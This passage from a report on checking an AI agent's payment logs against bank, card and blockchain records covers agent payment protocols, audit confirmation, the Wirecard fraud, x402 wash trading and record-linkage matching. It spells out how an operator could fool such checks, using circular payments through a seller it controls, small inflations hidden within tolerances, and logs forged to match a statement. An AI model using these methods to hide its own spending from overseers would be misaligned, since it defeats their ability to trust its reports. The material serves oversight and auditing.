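The card networks' programs focus more on identifying the agent. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), an approved agent signs its requests to a merchant's website. The signature includes a timestamp, a session identifier and a key identifier, and is valid only for that site and a particular operation, such as browsing or paying. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant checks a request by rebuilding the signed text from it and verifying the signature with the agent's public key.

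A merchant that saves these requests can later show which approved agent's key was used to place an order. If the user consents, the agent can also pass on an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a stored card, which helps show whom it was acting for. The signature is good evidence of the agent's identity, but because it comes from the agent, it is much weaker evidence of what the user asked for.

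Visa also has record-keeping rules for agent payments. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the framework to April 18, 2026. According to Goodwin, a company that lets users order through agents must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect it, and keep transaction-level records. That company is often the agent's operator, so the rule should produce better agent logs, but it doesn't by itself create a second record for an overseer to compare them with.

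Mastercard registers each agent and gives it "agentic tokens" to pay with in place of a card number. Other companies involved in the payment can then tell that an agent is taking part, which an ordinary card record doesn't show. The customer's monthly statement may not show it either.

Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), records the user's instruction in a chain of up to three signed layers. A credential provider vouches for the user's key, the user signs limits that name the agent's key, and the agent signs the final purchase. The agent's layer is split into payment details, which go to the network, and checkout details, which go to the merchant. A shared hash links the two, much as in AP2. Splitting the details this way protects the user's privacy, but an overseer who asks only the network won't learn what the agent bought.

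Under the specification, software can enforce limits such as amount and merchant, but descriptions such as brand, color and size are only informational. An agent told to buy white paper could buy yellow paper from an approved stationer for an approved amount and pass the enforceable checks. If the user confirms the final purchase in person, the agent only forwards what the user signed. The record then has no layer signed by the agent, but it is stronger evidence that the user consented.

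Visa was still testing agent payments in November 2026, when it extended the tests to merchants and payment processors, with more than 140 participants, according to Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*. Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International are working on a common framework that would link each agent to a verified operator, cardholder or business. RTTNews' *Ant International, Mastercard, Visa Collaborate On Know-Your-Agent Framework* (2026) reports that each network will keep its own checks.

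### x402 and blockchain records

Card fees are too high for very small purchases. x402 is an open standard that lets software pay for a web resource as part of requesting it. Payment is typically in a stablecoin such as USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar. Suppose the office agent pays one cent for a list of current paper prices. Under the specification, the server replies to the agent's request that payment is required and gives the price, the wallet to pay and the address of the resource. The agent signs a payment authorization and repeats the request. The server, or a service called a facilitator, verifies the authorization and settles the payment on a blockchain.

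Along with the data it bought, the agent receives a settlement result in a reply header that Fireblocks documents as PAYMENT-RESPONSE. The result includes a success flag, the blockchain transaction's hash and the network's identifier, but not the amount or the purchased resource. The payer's wallet address is optional in the specification, although Coinbase's version requires it.

In the specification's main example, the agent's signature covers only six fields: the payer, the payee, the amount, the authorization's start and end times, and a random number that prevents reuse. The address of the price list is sent with the payment in an optional field that the signature doesn't cover. The blockchain can therefore show, within seconds or minutes and more or less permanently, that one wallet paid another a cent, but not what the cent bought or whether the server sent a usable list.

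A wallet address does not show whether an agent or a person made a payment, because people can use x402 too. It also may not show which agent acted, since one operator may run many agents from a single wallet. The x402 specification leaves budgets and the grouping of related operations to developers.

If the harness logs an agent payment's settlement result, an overseer can use the transaction hash in it to find the blockchain transfer. Linking the payment to its authorization is harder, because x402's core messages have no field for an AP2 mandate. Developers have to add that link themselves, for example through the protocol's extensions. *Where an Agentic Payment Breaks Down*, by Allium, a company that sells blockchain data, argues that the authorization, payment request and transfer have no common key. This is too pessimistic about the request and the transfer, but more convincing about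 the authorization.

Records can also show the same amount in different units. A blockchain stores USDC in millionths, so $86.40 appears as 86,400,000, whereas an AP2 Payment Mandate uses cents and shows 8640. AP2's documentation defines the limits on a payment's amount as whole numbers of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50.

### Batched payments

Blockchain fees can exceed the value of a very small payment, so Circle, the company that issues USDC, combines payments. Buyers sign authorizations, which Circle's Gateway service collects instead of putting each one on the blockchain. Gateway works out the net change in each party's balance across thousands of payments and applies all the changes in one transaction. Payments can be as small as $0.000001. According to Circle, the buyer and the server still use the normal x402 exchange, so an agent's log could list every payment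 separately while the blockchain shows only the net changes.

If *p*ᵢⱼ is the total that party *i* pays party *j* within a batch, the balance of party *i* changes by:

Δᵢ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼᵢ − Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ

Suppose the office agent buys 1,000 price lookups from the data seller at $0.001 each, for $1.00 in total. In the same batch, the seller's agent pays the firm $0.80 for stock figures. The firm's balance falls by $0.20 and the seller's rises by $0.20, as if the firm had made a single payment of $0.20. If three companies each pay the next one $5 in a circle, none of their balances change.

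So the blockchain record can't confirm the 1,000 lookups or reveal an unlogged payment that another payment offset. That detail is in the individual signed authorizations, which pass through Circle's systems and aren't on the public blockchain. Circle says it can't forge payments because it can process only those signed with the agent's private key. It checks and combines the authorizations in a protected part of a computer processor, and the program on the blockchain verifies that processor's signature before it updates balances. This protects fairly well against invented payments, but an overseer still needs the individual authorizations to check whether the agent's log is complete.

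A processor's daily payout and a monthly API invoice lose detail in the same way, though in these cases the underlying entries usually remain in the company's own system.

### Record-keepers and fields compared

| Record-keeper | When the record appears | Main fields | What it usually omits | Does it identify the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card issuer and network | Seconds after the request, with the final charge days later | Card or token, merchant, amount, approval code | Items, delivery, instruction | Only with an agent-specific token |
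| Bank | When it processes the payment | Accounts, amount, date, sometimes the payer's reference | Items, delivery, instruction | No |
| Payment processor | At each attempted payment | Payment identifier, token, amount, result, refunds | Often the items, instruction | Only if a scheme passes this on |
| Seller | When it accepts the order, with later updates | Items, quantities, prices, address, shipping | Instruction | Possibly, with ACP or Visa's protocol |
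| API provider | At each call | Key, function, time, result, usage | Instruction | Usually only the key |
| Model provider | At each model call | Key, time, amount of text, sometimes messages | Whether the harness carried out the action | Usually only the key |
| Parties to an AP2 payment | At approval and at acceptance or rejection | Signed checkout, limits, payee, amount, receipts | Delivery | The agent's key, if the user was absent |
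| Blockchain, single x402 payment | Seconds or minutes after settlement begins | Wallets, amount, time, transaction hash | Resource, delivery, instruction | Only the wallet |
| Blockchain, Circle batch | When the batch settles | Net balance changes | Individual payments, resource, delivery, instruction | Only the wallet |

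## Whether the outside record is beyond the operator's control

An outside record helps an overseer only if the operator could not have written it or changed it before the overseer saw it. An operator could edit the PDF of a genuine card statement before handing it over. An operator that owns a seller could write false entries in the seller's order history, so that history doesn't help even if it reaches the overseer unchanged.

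### Forwarded statements and read-only access

The simplest method is for the operator to download the March card statement and forward it, which is quick and doesn't need anyone else's agreement. But the operator could change an amount, delete the line for the office chair or never mention a second card. If the bank digitally signs its statements, an edit will be detectable, but a missing card won't be. A forwarded statement is therefore good enough for finding honest mistakes but offers little protection against a dishonest operator.

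With read-only access, the overseer looks at the bank's own records. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation* mentions that some financial institutions offer read-only access to transactions or balances. Open banking rules allow similar access through software. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must share payment account data with a licensed provider if the customer consents. The US consumer finance regulator issued a comparable rule in 2024 but reopened it for reconsideration the following year.

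The customer still decides which accounts to connect and can withdraw consent. The overseer therefore gets an accurate view of a connected account but can't be sure the agent didn't pay from one that isn't connected. Whose login the overseer uses also matters, because if the operator shares its screen or copies the bank's data into a dashboard it hosts, the data passes through the operator's software before the overseer sees it.

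### Direct confirmation under AS 2310

In a more formal method, called confirmation, auditors ask a third party to state in writing what its records show. The current US rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The auditor must choose the items to confirm, send the request directly to the third party and receive the reply directly. If the reply goes to anyone else, the auditor must ask the third party to resend it directly. If the third party doesn't, the auditor must treat the request as unanswered. The same applies if the third party replies only orally.

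A direct request is reliable only if it goes to the outside party's real address. Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, told its auditors to send requests about one account to an address that belonged to one of its own lawyers, according to Fortune (2020). AS 2310 requires auditors to check the address, and lists a reply from a different address as a possible sign of interception. Likewise, an overseer writing to the stationer should not take the email address from the agent log.

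Auditors may send requests through an electronic service only if the audited company cannot override the service's controls, for instance through ownership or a contract. The operator's dashboard would not meet this condition.

The wording of the request also affects the strength of the evidence. An auditor could ask the stationer whether it sold the firm ten boxes for $86.40 on March 2, or ask it to list every order from the firm's account that month. The PCAOB says that a blank form, which the third party fills in, may produce more reliable evidence but fewer replies. An open request also tests whether the agent's log is complete, because the stationer's list might include an order missing from the log. A request for a reply only if something is wrong provides much weaker evidence, since silence may mean that nobody read it.

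AS 2310 requires direct evidence for cash held by third parties and for money that customers owe. It has no such requirement for ordinary purchases, so an auditor could sign off the firm's accounts without writing to the stationer. Confirmation is also slow, so it suits a few large balances or a sample of orders better than thousands of API calls. A bank will normally reply only with its customer's permission.

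### Legal demands, standing reports and privacy

A court or regulator can demand records without the operator's consent. In US civil cases, a party can subpoena records from a bank or seller that isn't involved in the dispute, while a private auditor generally has no such power. The demand has to specify which records it covers, and those records may no longer exist, particularly messages stored by a model provider. Federal agencies that want an individual's bank records usually have to notify the customer first. Getting records from abroad requires help from the country where they are held. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020. Police in Singapore began assisting German investigators that July and were still doing so in 2023, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police statement on Wirecard* (2023).

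Some third parties report on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. US card processors tell the IRS how much each merchant received, with a total for every month. The merchant can't edit the report or leave out a bad month. But the report doesn't list individual sales, and tax confidentiality rules generally keep it from other overseers unless the taxpayer consents.

Privacy law limits every route. A statement for a shared card includes employees' purchases, and a model provider's stored messages may include anything the user told the agent. European data protection law restricts an overseer to the personal data needed for the check. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to settle the claim and that access and retention be limited. To check the paper order, an overseer needs the items, amount, date and order number, but not the name of the person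 who signed for the delivery.

| Route | Can the operator change the record on the way? | What may be missing | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forwarded statement | Yes | Any page or account the operator leaves out | Anyone the operator sends it to |
| Read-only access | Not if the overseer has its own login | Accounts the operator doesn't connect | Overseers with the customer's consent |
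| Direct confirmation | Not if the address is genuine | Third parties the overseer doesn't know about | Auditors, usually with the customer's consent |
| Legal demand | No | Deleted records and anything outside the demand | Courts, regulators and parties to a case |
| Standing report | No | Individual transactions, if the report gives totals | Usually only the authority that receives it |

### What Wirecard's auditors received

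Wirecard reported large revenues from partner companies in Asia that supposedly processed card payments for it. It claimed that a trustee held the cash from this business in escrow accounts at the Singapore bank OCBC. The trustee was Citadelle, a Singapore firm with a single shareholder. According to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, Wirecard announced on June 22, 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing.

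The accounting firm EY had audited Wirecard for about a decade. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that in February and March 2016 EY did ask the trustee, Citadelle, to confirm the balances. Citadelle's director replied, truthfully, that it held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries. When EY asked Wirecard to clarify, Wirecard's head of accounting answered that the reply covered only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely come.

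On March 29, the director emailed EY three letters confirming the balances. He had taken the wording from a document that Wirecard's chief operating officer sent him, according to *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* (Alkhatib, 2025). In September 2025, a Singapore judge convicted him over 13 such letters, which covered nearly €1.1 billion. The director denied knowing of any scheme to defraud Wirecard and its subsidiaries.

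These letters went straight from the third party to the auditor, as confirmations should, but they were worthless because Wirecard executives supplied the contents. One of those executives testified that in later years he made fake bank statements and confirmations for Citadelle to pass on to EY. Asking Wirecard to explain the first reply was a similar mistake, because it gave the company a chance to fix the evidence.

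The bank, OCBC, was the better source. From 2016 to 2018 EY didn't ask it about the accounts and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee, Citadelle, and from Wirecard itself, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. Singapore's bank secrecy laws restrict what banks can disclose, but a customer can permit disclosure in writing, so EY could have asked Citadelle to authorize a reply. EY has said that the laws required it to rely on the trustee. Singapore police say that Citadelle had no such accounts or balances, so OCBC could not have confirmed them. If Citadelle had refused to authorize the request, that would also have been a warning. EY maintains that it was deceived by the fraud and that its auditors acted professionally and in good faith.

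Wirecard's supervisory board later hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) found that the trustee's confirmations were the only support for about €1 billion in payments into the escrow accounts. KPMG received no bank statements for these payments, and nearly everything Wirecard did provide was an electronic copy that KPMG couldn't authenticate. KPMG concluded that it couldn't say whether the partner revenues existed, which in Zhao's terms is "undecidable". Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) was more favorable, listing the balance confirmations among the evidence for the revenues.

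KPMG did verify another €85 million in payments from bank statements. The bank was Wirecard Bank, which Wirecard owned.

By then Wirecard claimed that two other Asian banks managed the accounts. KPMG had seen bank confirmations from March 2020 but wanted replies directly from the banks' responsible offices, and the pandemic delayed those replies. In June the two banks reported that they couldn't match the account numbers, according to a Wirecard statement that The Edge Singapore reproduced. dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the presiding judge in the Munich criminal trial said no sign of real business with the partners had emerged. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, says that the business was real and that others stole the profits. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives January 14 as the date for the verdict.

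### Counterparties that the operator controls

The occurrence test works only if the outside record contains only real purchases by the agent (*R* ⊆ *A*). If the operator also controls the seller, it can add the same false purchase to the agent log and the seller's order system. The two records will then agree, no matter how the overseer obtains them.

Common ownership, as with Wirecard Bank, is the most obvious form of control. A subsidiary's records may be accurate on routine business, but its parent company can tell it what to enter. An operator that runs several agents may not need a second company. It can have one agent sell data to another, each with its own wallet and log, and the blockchain will show two addresses but not that the same operator controls both. A sham seller may have a website, a product list and a merchant account but no real customers. Companies with different owners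 can also agree to record the same false event, as Citadelle's director did with Wirecard's executives.

A signature on the seller's record doesn't solve this. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt for the call. The design assumes that at least one of those services is honest, and a single receipt can't reveal a service that colludes with the operator. As a partial remedy, Figuera suggests looking for receipts from every other service that a real action would have involved. This works for a trip with an airline, a hotel and a car rental company, but not for the purchase of a single data file.

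### Real payments between controlled accounts

Suppose the office agent's operator secretly sets up a data seller and puts $500 in the agent's wallet. The agent pays the seller $500 for a market report. The harness logs the purchase, the seller records a sale and the blockchain shows the transfer. The seller then sends the $500 to another of the operator's wallets, and the operator uses it to refill the agent's wallet. After 100 rounds, all three records show $50,000 in purchases, but the operator still has its $500, minus any fees.

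Reconciliation finds no mismatch here in either direction, because every payment happened. It can't show whether the seller is independent, whether the report was worth $500 or whether there was a report at all.

Controlling the seller is less useful for hiding purchases, because the bank or blockchain will still have a record of the payment even if the agent and the seller both leave it out of theirs. To hide the purchase, the operator would also have to control the payment record, or pay with something like store credit.

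### Artificial trading in x402 payments

x402 payments usually settle on public blockchains, so researchers can look for such circular payments. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on the Base blockchain in the 280 days up to June 23, 2026.

The usual signs of fake trading are less useful here. Investigators typically look for machine-like timing, identical amounts and groups of accounts with a single source of funds. But real agents are automated, an honest API may charge $0.001 for every call, and companies that manage wallets for many customers' agents often fund them all from one treasury. Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money ever reaches anyone outside the payer's control. They used shared funding and suspiciously similar addresses to group wallets into linked clusters, and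 then sorted the payments:

- 21.2% were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated inside a closed cluster. These payments made up 54.1% of the total value.
- 63.8% stayed inside a linked cluster that wasn't fully closed. This doesn't prove that one party controlled both sides, since a wallet company's internal transfers can look the same.
- 15.0% had no identified link between payer and recipient. They may be independent purchases, or the link may simply be unknown.

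The estimate of genuine trade therefore ranges from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The upper figure covers all trade that was not provably artificial. The lower figure covers only trade that demonstrably reached a service in the main public catalog of x402 sellers, and it is probably too low because a real seller doesn't have to join the catalog.

Fake payments cost their makers almost nothing, because facilitators cover the blockchain fees. Ling and colleagues put the fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. It is also easy to appear to be a seller. The catalog's 25,163 listings on Base lead to only 811 payment addresses, and only 249 of those have ever earned $10. Two sites that generate listings from templates account for 77% of the catalog and have together earned about $2,234.

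Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, also discards much of the volume. Of the $52.7 million counted on three blockchains since May 2025, $25.6 million remains after removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Hodge estimates that agents, as opposed to ordinary scripts, made between 0.6% and 7.5% of those payments by value. The filters are fairly crude, since an honest new seller may have fewer than ten buyers and a real agent may use only one service.

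According to Four Pillars, the data company Artemis classed an average of 63.9% of x402 transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90.2% on the worst day. Artemis keeps its exact rules secret to make them harder to evade, so others can't check them. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which uses Artemis data up to April 2026, puts the volume at $15.0 million after removing identified wash trades (fake trades with oneself) and tests.

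These figures cover different periods and blockchains, and some count payments while others count dollars, so they don't give a single rate of fakery. But they all suggest that an overseer shouldn't treat a matching x402 transfer as evidence that the seller was independent. A matching card payment to a well-known stationer is much better evidence of that.

An agent's online reputation may also be within its operator's control. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for registering agents and their reviews on blockchains. Owners cannot review their own agents under this system, but they can get around the restriction by using an unconnected wallet. The study flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated fake identities. Without those reviewers, 87% of the rated agents on Base would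 have no valid reviews. Creating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents on any of the three blockchains.

### Checking whether a counterparty is independent

An overseer can start by checking company registers for shared owners, directors and addresses. KPMG received no evidence that anyone had assessed the reliability or conflicts of interest of Wirecard's trustee, Citadelle, before its appointment. According to Alkhatib, Citadelle provided secretarial services to 30 companies that belonged to a longtime business partner of Wirecard's chief operating officer, including two Senjo companies. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* names Senjo as one of Wirecard's supposed partners in Asia.

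Registers often name only the formal owners, who may be acting for someone else. Privacy rules can also block a search for the real owners. In 2022, the EU's highest court struck down general public access to registers of companies' real owners, although people with a legitimate interest can still seek access.

Technical links are also worth checking. If the buyer and seller sign with the same secret key, one party almost certainly controls both or has shared the key. A shared cloud host is weak evidence of common control, because thousands of unrelated companies use the same one. A shared cloud account is much stronger evidence. Shared funding falls between these, for the reason Ling and colleagues give. It becomes more suspicious if the seller's receipts return to the wallet that funded the buyer. Anyone can trace this on a public blockchain, but with ordinary bank accounts the overseer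 would also need the seller's statements.

A record is more convincing if its writer would lose by making a false entry. The stationer normally has no reason to record a $900 sale that never happened, because it would owe tax on the income and its stock would no longer match its books. The firm doesn't want to pay for a chair it never received. Their interests are no longer opposed if both earn rewards for each transaction, or if the seller secretly returns part of the price. Under AS 2310, auditors should consider what they know about a third party's incentives before they choose whom to ask.

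The overseer can also look for a third record. The German parliament's special investigator criticized EY for failing to fully check the payment systems of two of Wirecard's partners, which should have contained the underlying card transactions. For a sale of data, the seller's hosting company might be able to confirm that a file of about the right size left the server. Tax filings can make fake sales expensive, though less so under a value-added tax, because the buyer may reclaim what the seller pays. For physical goods, a sham seller has to ship something to get a carrier's delivery record. But some online sellers who fake reviews mail cheap or empty parcels to get real tracking numbers, so a genuine delivery record doesn't prove what was in the box.

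## Pairing and matching the two sets of records, step by step

Once an overseer has an outside record that the operator couldn't alter, they still have to compare it with the agent log. A person can check ten purchases by eye, but an agent may make thousands of payments a month, so a program usually does most of the comparing. The program's rules affect which differences a person sees.

### The procedure

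1. Choose the account and the period. Take every entry for them from both records, plus any entries still open from the previous period.
2. Convert both records to the same currency, units, time zone and payee names, and keep the originals.
3. Pair entries that share a reference, such as an order number. Remove both from the pool so that no later step can use them again.
4. Among the rest, pair entries with the same amount and payee if the outside entry's date falls within a set number of days after the log's date.
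5. Look for groups, where one outside entry covers several log entries or the reverse.
6. Compare the fields of every pair and group, and accept differences within a set tolerance.
7. List every break, in both directions.
8. Carry forward the entries that are only waiting for the other record to catch up.

The sequence of the rules matters because two unrelated entries often share an amount but rarely share an order number. If the program makes the reliable pairs first, fewer entries remain for the weaker rules to mismatch.

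### Accounts, dates, currencies and names

Choosing which account to check is easy when an agent pays by card but harder when it pays in USDC, because its money may be split between its wallet and a Circle balance for very small payments. Alexandra (2026), in *How to Reconcile AI Agent USDC Spend (2026)*, recommends comparing both balances every day with the agent's total in the firm's books and, if they don't agree, freezing the agent's session before adding money.

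The two records also need the same cutoff. If the harness logs times in UTC and the bank uses New York time, a purchase at 11:30 p.m. in New York on March 31 will be dated March in the bank's records and April in the log.

The blockchain records USDC amounts in millionths, so the program has to convert them into dollars. Allium also recommends recording the dollar value at the time of the transfer and checking who issued the token, because another token may imitate USDC.

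Payee names are harder to match, because the log may have "Northside Paper" where the card statement has "NSP*ONLINE 4471". The usual solution is a table that lists each seller's billing names. The overseer should keep this table, because an operator that controls it could list an unknown company's name as one of Northside Paper's billing names.

### Pairing on a shared reference

A reference is only useful for pairing if it identifies one payment. Alexandra warns against matching Circle's batched payments by blockchain transaction hash, because many purchases can share one hash. Circle's search tool also returns an identifier for each transfer, which is a better key.

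The program should also use each reference only once, a precaution missing from the original check by Dai and colleagues. If a log lists order 5512 twice but the card was charged only once, the second log entry should remain unpaired.

The harness can make pairing easier by opening a log entry before the agent pays. For an x402 payment, Alexandra suggests saving the server's price request before the wallet signs, then adding the settlement result to the same entry. A harness that writes an entry only after a successful payment will not record payments that failed or that the spending rules blocked.

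An x402 facilitator may report that it sent a transaction to the blockchain but couldn't yet confirm it. Alexandra treats such a payment as open and advises against retrying it until the outcome is known, because the agent could otherwise pay twice.

### Pairing on amount, date and payee

Let a log entry have amount *a* and date *d*, and let an outside entry have amount *b* and date *e*. With a window of *w* days, the two are candidates for a pair if the payees agree and:

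*a* = *b* and 0 ≤ *e* − *d* ≤ *w*

A card charge may reach the statement several days after the purchase, so a window that is too short will miss real pairs. A long window makes matches ambiguous if the agent often pays the same price. For example, if it buys a $10 report every day and the window is four days, each charge could match up to five log entries.

A program that pairs each payment with the first candidate it finds can create false breaks. Suppose the log has $50 payments on March 2 and March 5, and the statement has $50 charges from the same seller on March 3 and March 5. When charges can post up to three days after a payment, the March 2 payment fits either charge, but the March 5 payment fits only the March 5 charge. If the program pairs the March 2 payment with the March 5 charge, the March 5 payment and the March 3 charge are left over, even though both payments could have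 been paired. The program should choose the combination that leaves the fewest entries unpaired.

Even then, the program may not identify the right entry. If the operator adds a false $10 report to a month of real ones, the program will find one log entry too many, but it may pair the false report and leave a real one unpaired.

### Groups of entries

Grouping handles cases like the stationer's two shipments, which led to two charges for one order. It also handles cases where a shipping company combines a week of labels into one charge.

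With enough log entries to choose from, some group of them can add up to almost any total. A set of *n* entries has 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, so 20 unpaired log entries form 1,048,575 groups. If the 20 entries add up to less than $1,000, the groups have fewer than 100,000 possible totals in whole cents, an average of more than ten groups per total. A program that accepts any group with the right sum could therefore match many charges to entries that have nothing to do with them. It should consider only entries for the same payee within a few days, and preferably use the seller's list of what each charge covers.

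Deductions create a similar problem for agents that sell things. Mengawade's *The resolution gap* describes a merchant that takes $100,000 in card payments, refunds $2,000 and pays $1,500 in fees. It expects a deposit of $96,500, but the bank receives $95,700. The processor's statement shows that it withheld the other $800 as a reserve. Without that statement, the merchant could only guess that a reserve explained the difference. Mengawade, whose company sells reconciliation software, recommends checking the deduction against the merchant's reserve terms and passing the item to a person if the software can't confirm it.

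### Tolerances

Some paired entries will differ slightly for innocent reasons. If the agent buys something priced in euros, the harness may estimate the dollar cost with one exchange rate while the card network uses another the next day. A tolerance of 2% might be reasonable for such purchases, but it can usually be zero for domestic card purchases. EU rules for reporting derivatives trades similarly set tolerances for individual fields.

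A tolerance on each payment can add up to a large allowance. With a tolerance of $1, an operator could inflate each of 200 logged payments by 99 cents, or $198 in total, without causing a break. The overseer should therefore add up the accepted differences, keeping their signs. Genuine rounding errors mostly cancel out. If they are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.5 and +0.5 cents, their sum over 200 payments has a standard deviation of about 4 cents, so a sum of $198 would be very suspicious.

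Like the comparison rules in the tests by Dai and colleagues, tolerances need to be fixed before anyone looks at the breaks.

### Scoring uncertain pairs

Fixed rules work poorly when some fields agree and others don't. Counting the fields that agree doesn't solve this. The Statistical Society of Canada (SSC) points out that counting can produce ties and gives every field equal weight, even though some are more informative than others.

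Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) gives the standard alternative. They developed it to find records of the same person in two files. The UK Ministry of Justice's free program Splink uses their model, and people have also used it to link financial transactions, according to Real World Data Science (2023).

The model needs two probabilities for each field. One is *m*, the chance that the field agrees if the two entries describe the same event. The other is *u*, the chance that it agrees if they describe different events. A field's weight is:

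- log₂(*m*/*u*) if it agrees
- log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)) if it disagrees
- 0 if one of the records doesn't have it

The weights add up to a score, and each extra point doubles the odds that the pair is real.

Suppose the log has a $24.95 payment to Northside Paper on March 10, and the statement has a $24.95 charge from "NSP*ONLINE" on March 12. The program doesn't recognize the billing name. With invented but plausible probabilities, and a three-day window for the date, the score is 7.4:

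| Field | *m* | *u* | Result | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | 0.98 | 0.01 | Agrees | +6.6 |
| Date | 0.95 | 0.12 | Agrees | +3.0 |
| Payee | 0.80 | 0.05 | Disagrees | −2.2 |

This looks convincing, but it ignores how rare real pairs are. Suppose 24 log entries and 14 outside entries remain after the reference step. They form 336 possible pairs, and the overseer expects about seven to be real, so the odds for a random pair are 7 to 329, or 1 to 47. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* includes these odds as a starting weight, here log₂(1/47) = −5.6. The total score *S* is therefore 1.8, and the probability that the pair is real is:

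2^*S* / (1 + 2^*S*) ≈ 78%

If the program had recognized the billing name, the payee's weight would have been +4.0 instead of −2.2. The total would then be 8.0 and the probability 99.6%.

### Choosing the threshold

The overseer has to decide what score is high enough. With the same probabilities and odds, a larger set of 1,000 real pairs and 47,000 false ones would give roughly these results:

| Lowest score accepted | Weakest pairs accepted | Real pairs missed | False pairs accepted |
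| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | All three fields agree | 255 | 3 |
| 1 | Only amount and date agree | 69 | 56 |
| 0 | Only amount and payee agree | 30 | 77 |
| −5 | Only date and payee agree | 15 | 356 |

These figures consider each pair separately. Allowing each entry to join only one pair would remove some of the false ones.

For an overseer, accepting a false pair is usually worse than missing a true one. A missed pair takes someone a few minutes to check, but a false pair can hide both a logged purchase that never happened and a payment that the harness didn't log, because the two records appear to match.

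Fellegi and Sunter use two thresholds. The program accepts pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. With thresholds of 5 and −5, it would accept 748 pairs, three of them false, and send 594 for review. Fellegi and Sunter prove that, for given limits on both kinds of error, ranking pairs by *m*/*u* leaves the fewest for review. They add that manual review is expensive and that linking the files may not be worthwhile if too many pairs need it.

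Low-scoring pairs can still be worth reviewing. A pair that agrees on date and payee but not on amount may be a real purchase logged at the wrong price, which is one of the problems the overseer is looking for.

The model assumes that fields agree or disagree independently among real pairs, and likewise among false ones. Payments often break this assumption. If a seller charges $10 for everything, two different purchases from that seller will agree on the amount as well as the payee. If *u* for the amount is really 0.5 for this seller, the amount's weight falls from 6.6 to 1.0, and the probability that a pair agreeing on all three fields is real falls from 99.6% to 84%. Fellegi and Sunter thought linkage would be fairly robust to such problems if the files had enough identifying information, but records of thousands of API calls at the same price may not have enough.

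Their model can at least give rare values more weight. In their example, agreement on a rare surname is stronger evidence of a match than agreement on a common one. Similarly, two entries for $86.40 are more likely to belong together than two entries for $10.00.

The overseer also needs reasonable values for *m* and *u*. Fellegi and Sunter show how to calculate them from known error rates or estimate them from the two files. A simpler method here is to count how often payee names and dates agree in pairs that share a reference. This may overestimate agreement in the other pairs, since sellers that pass on order numbers probably keep tidier records than those that don't.

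Two files of 100,000 entries have ten billion possible pairs, so programs that match large files usually compare only entries in the same "block", such as the same week. This reduces false pairs but misses any real pair whose entries fall in different blocks.

The probabilities describe ordinary mistakes and coincidences, and none of these steps is designed to detect forgery. An operator that sees the card statement before finishing its log can make every field agree.

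### A month with 200 payments

Suppose the office agent's log for March has 200 payments and the card issuer's file has 190 entries. No items were open at the end of February. The issuer's file includes order numbers where sellers supplied them.

| Step | Log entries | Outside entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 200 | 190 |
| Paired by order number | 176 | 176 |
| Paired by amount, date and payee | 7 | 7 |
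| Grouped | 12 | 2 |
| Left over | 5 | 5 |

The groups are 12 shipping labels that the shipping company billed in two charges. They account for the whole difference between the entry counts of 200 and 190, so comparing the counts would not reveal the ten breaks. Every pair and group matches to the cent.

| Left in the log | Amount | Left in the outside record | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toner, not yet settled | $120.00 | Monthly card fee | $12.00 |
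| Envelopes, not yet settled | $35.00 | Paper statement fee | $3.00 |
| Folders, not yet settled | $45.00 | Refund from the stationer | −$50.00 |
| Desk lamp, declined | $60.00 | Office chair, bought by an employee | $235.00 |
| Monitor stand, declined | $140.00 | Agent payment missing from the log | $200.00 |
| Total | $400.00 | Total | $400.00 |

The paired entries come to $11,600 in each record, and both records total $12,000. The log contains two purchases that the issuer declined and omits a $200 payment that the agent made, but an overseer who compared only the totals would conclude that it was correct. The program can show only that these entries have no pair, so the explanations in the table come from further inquiries.

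The overseer carries the three unsettled purchases forward to April with their original dates. If the overseer dropped them, they would look like false purchases in March, and their charges would look like unlogged payments in April. But an item shouldn't stay open indefinitely, so if the toner charge still hasn't appeared by mid-April, the overseer should ask the stationer or the issuer about it.

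### The Synapse shortfall

The collapse of Synapse Financial Technologies in 2024 shows how badly reconciliation can fail when only one company knows how to divide a pooled total among customers. Synapse connected about 100 financial apps with four US banks. Customers saw their balances in an app, while the banks kept most of the money in accounts that combined many customers' funds. Synapse's ledger was supposed to track how much belonged to each customer and where it was.

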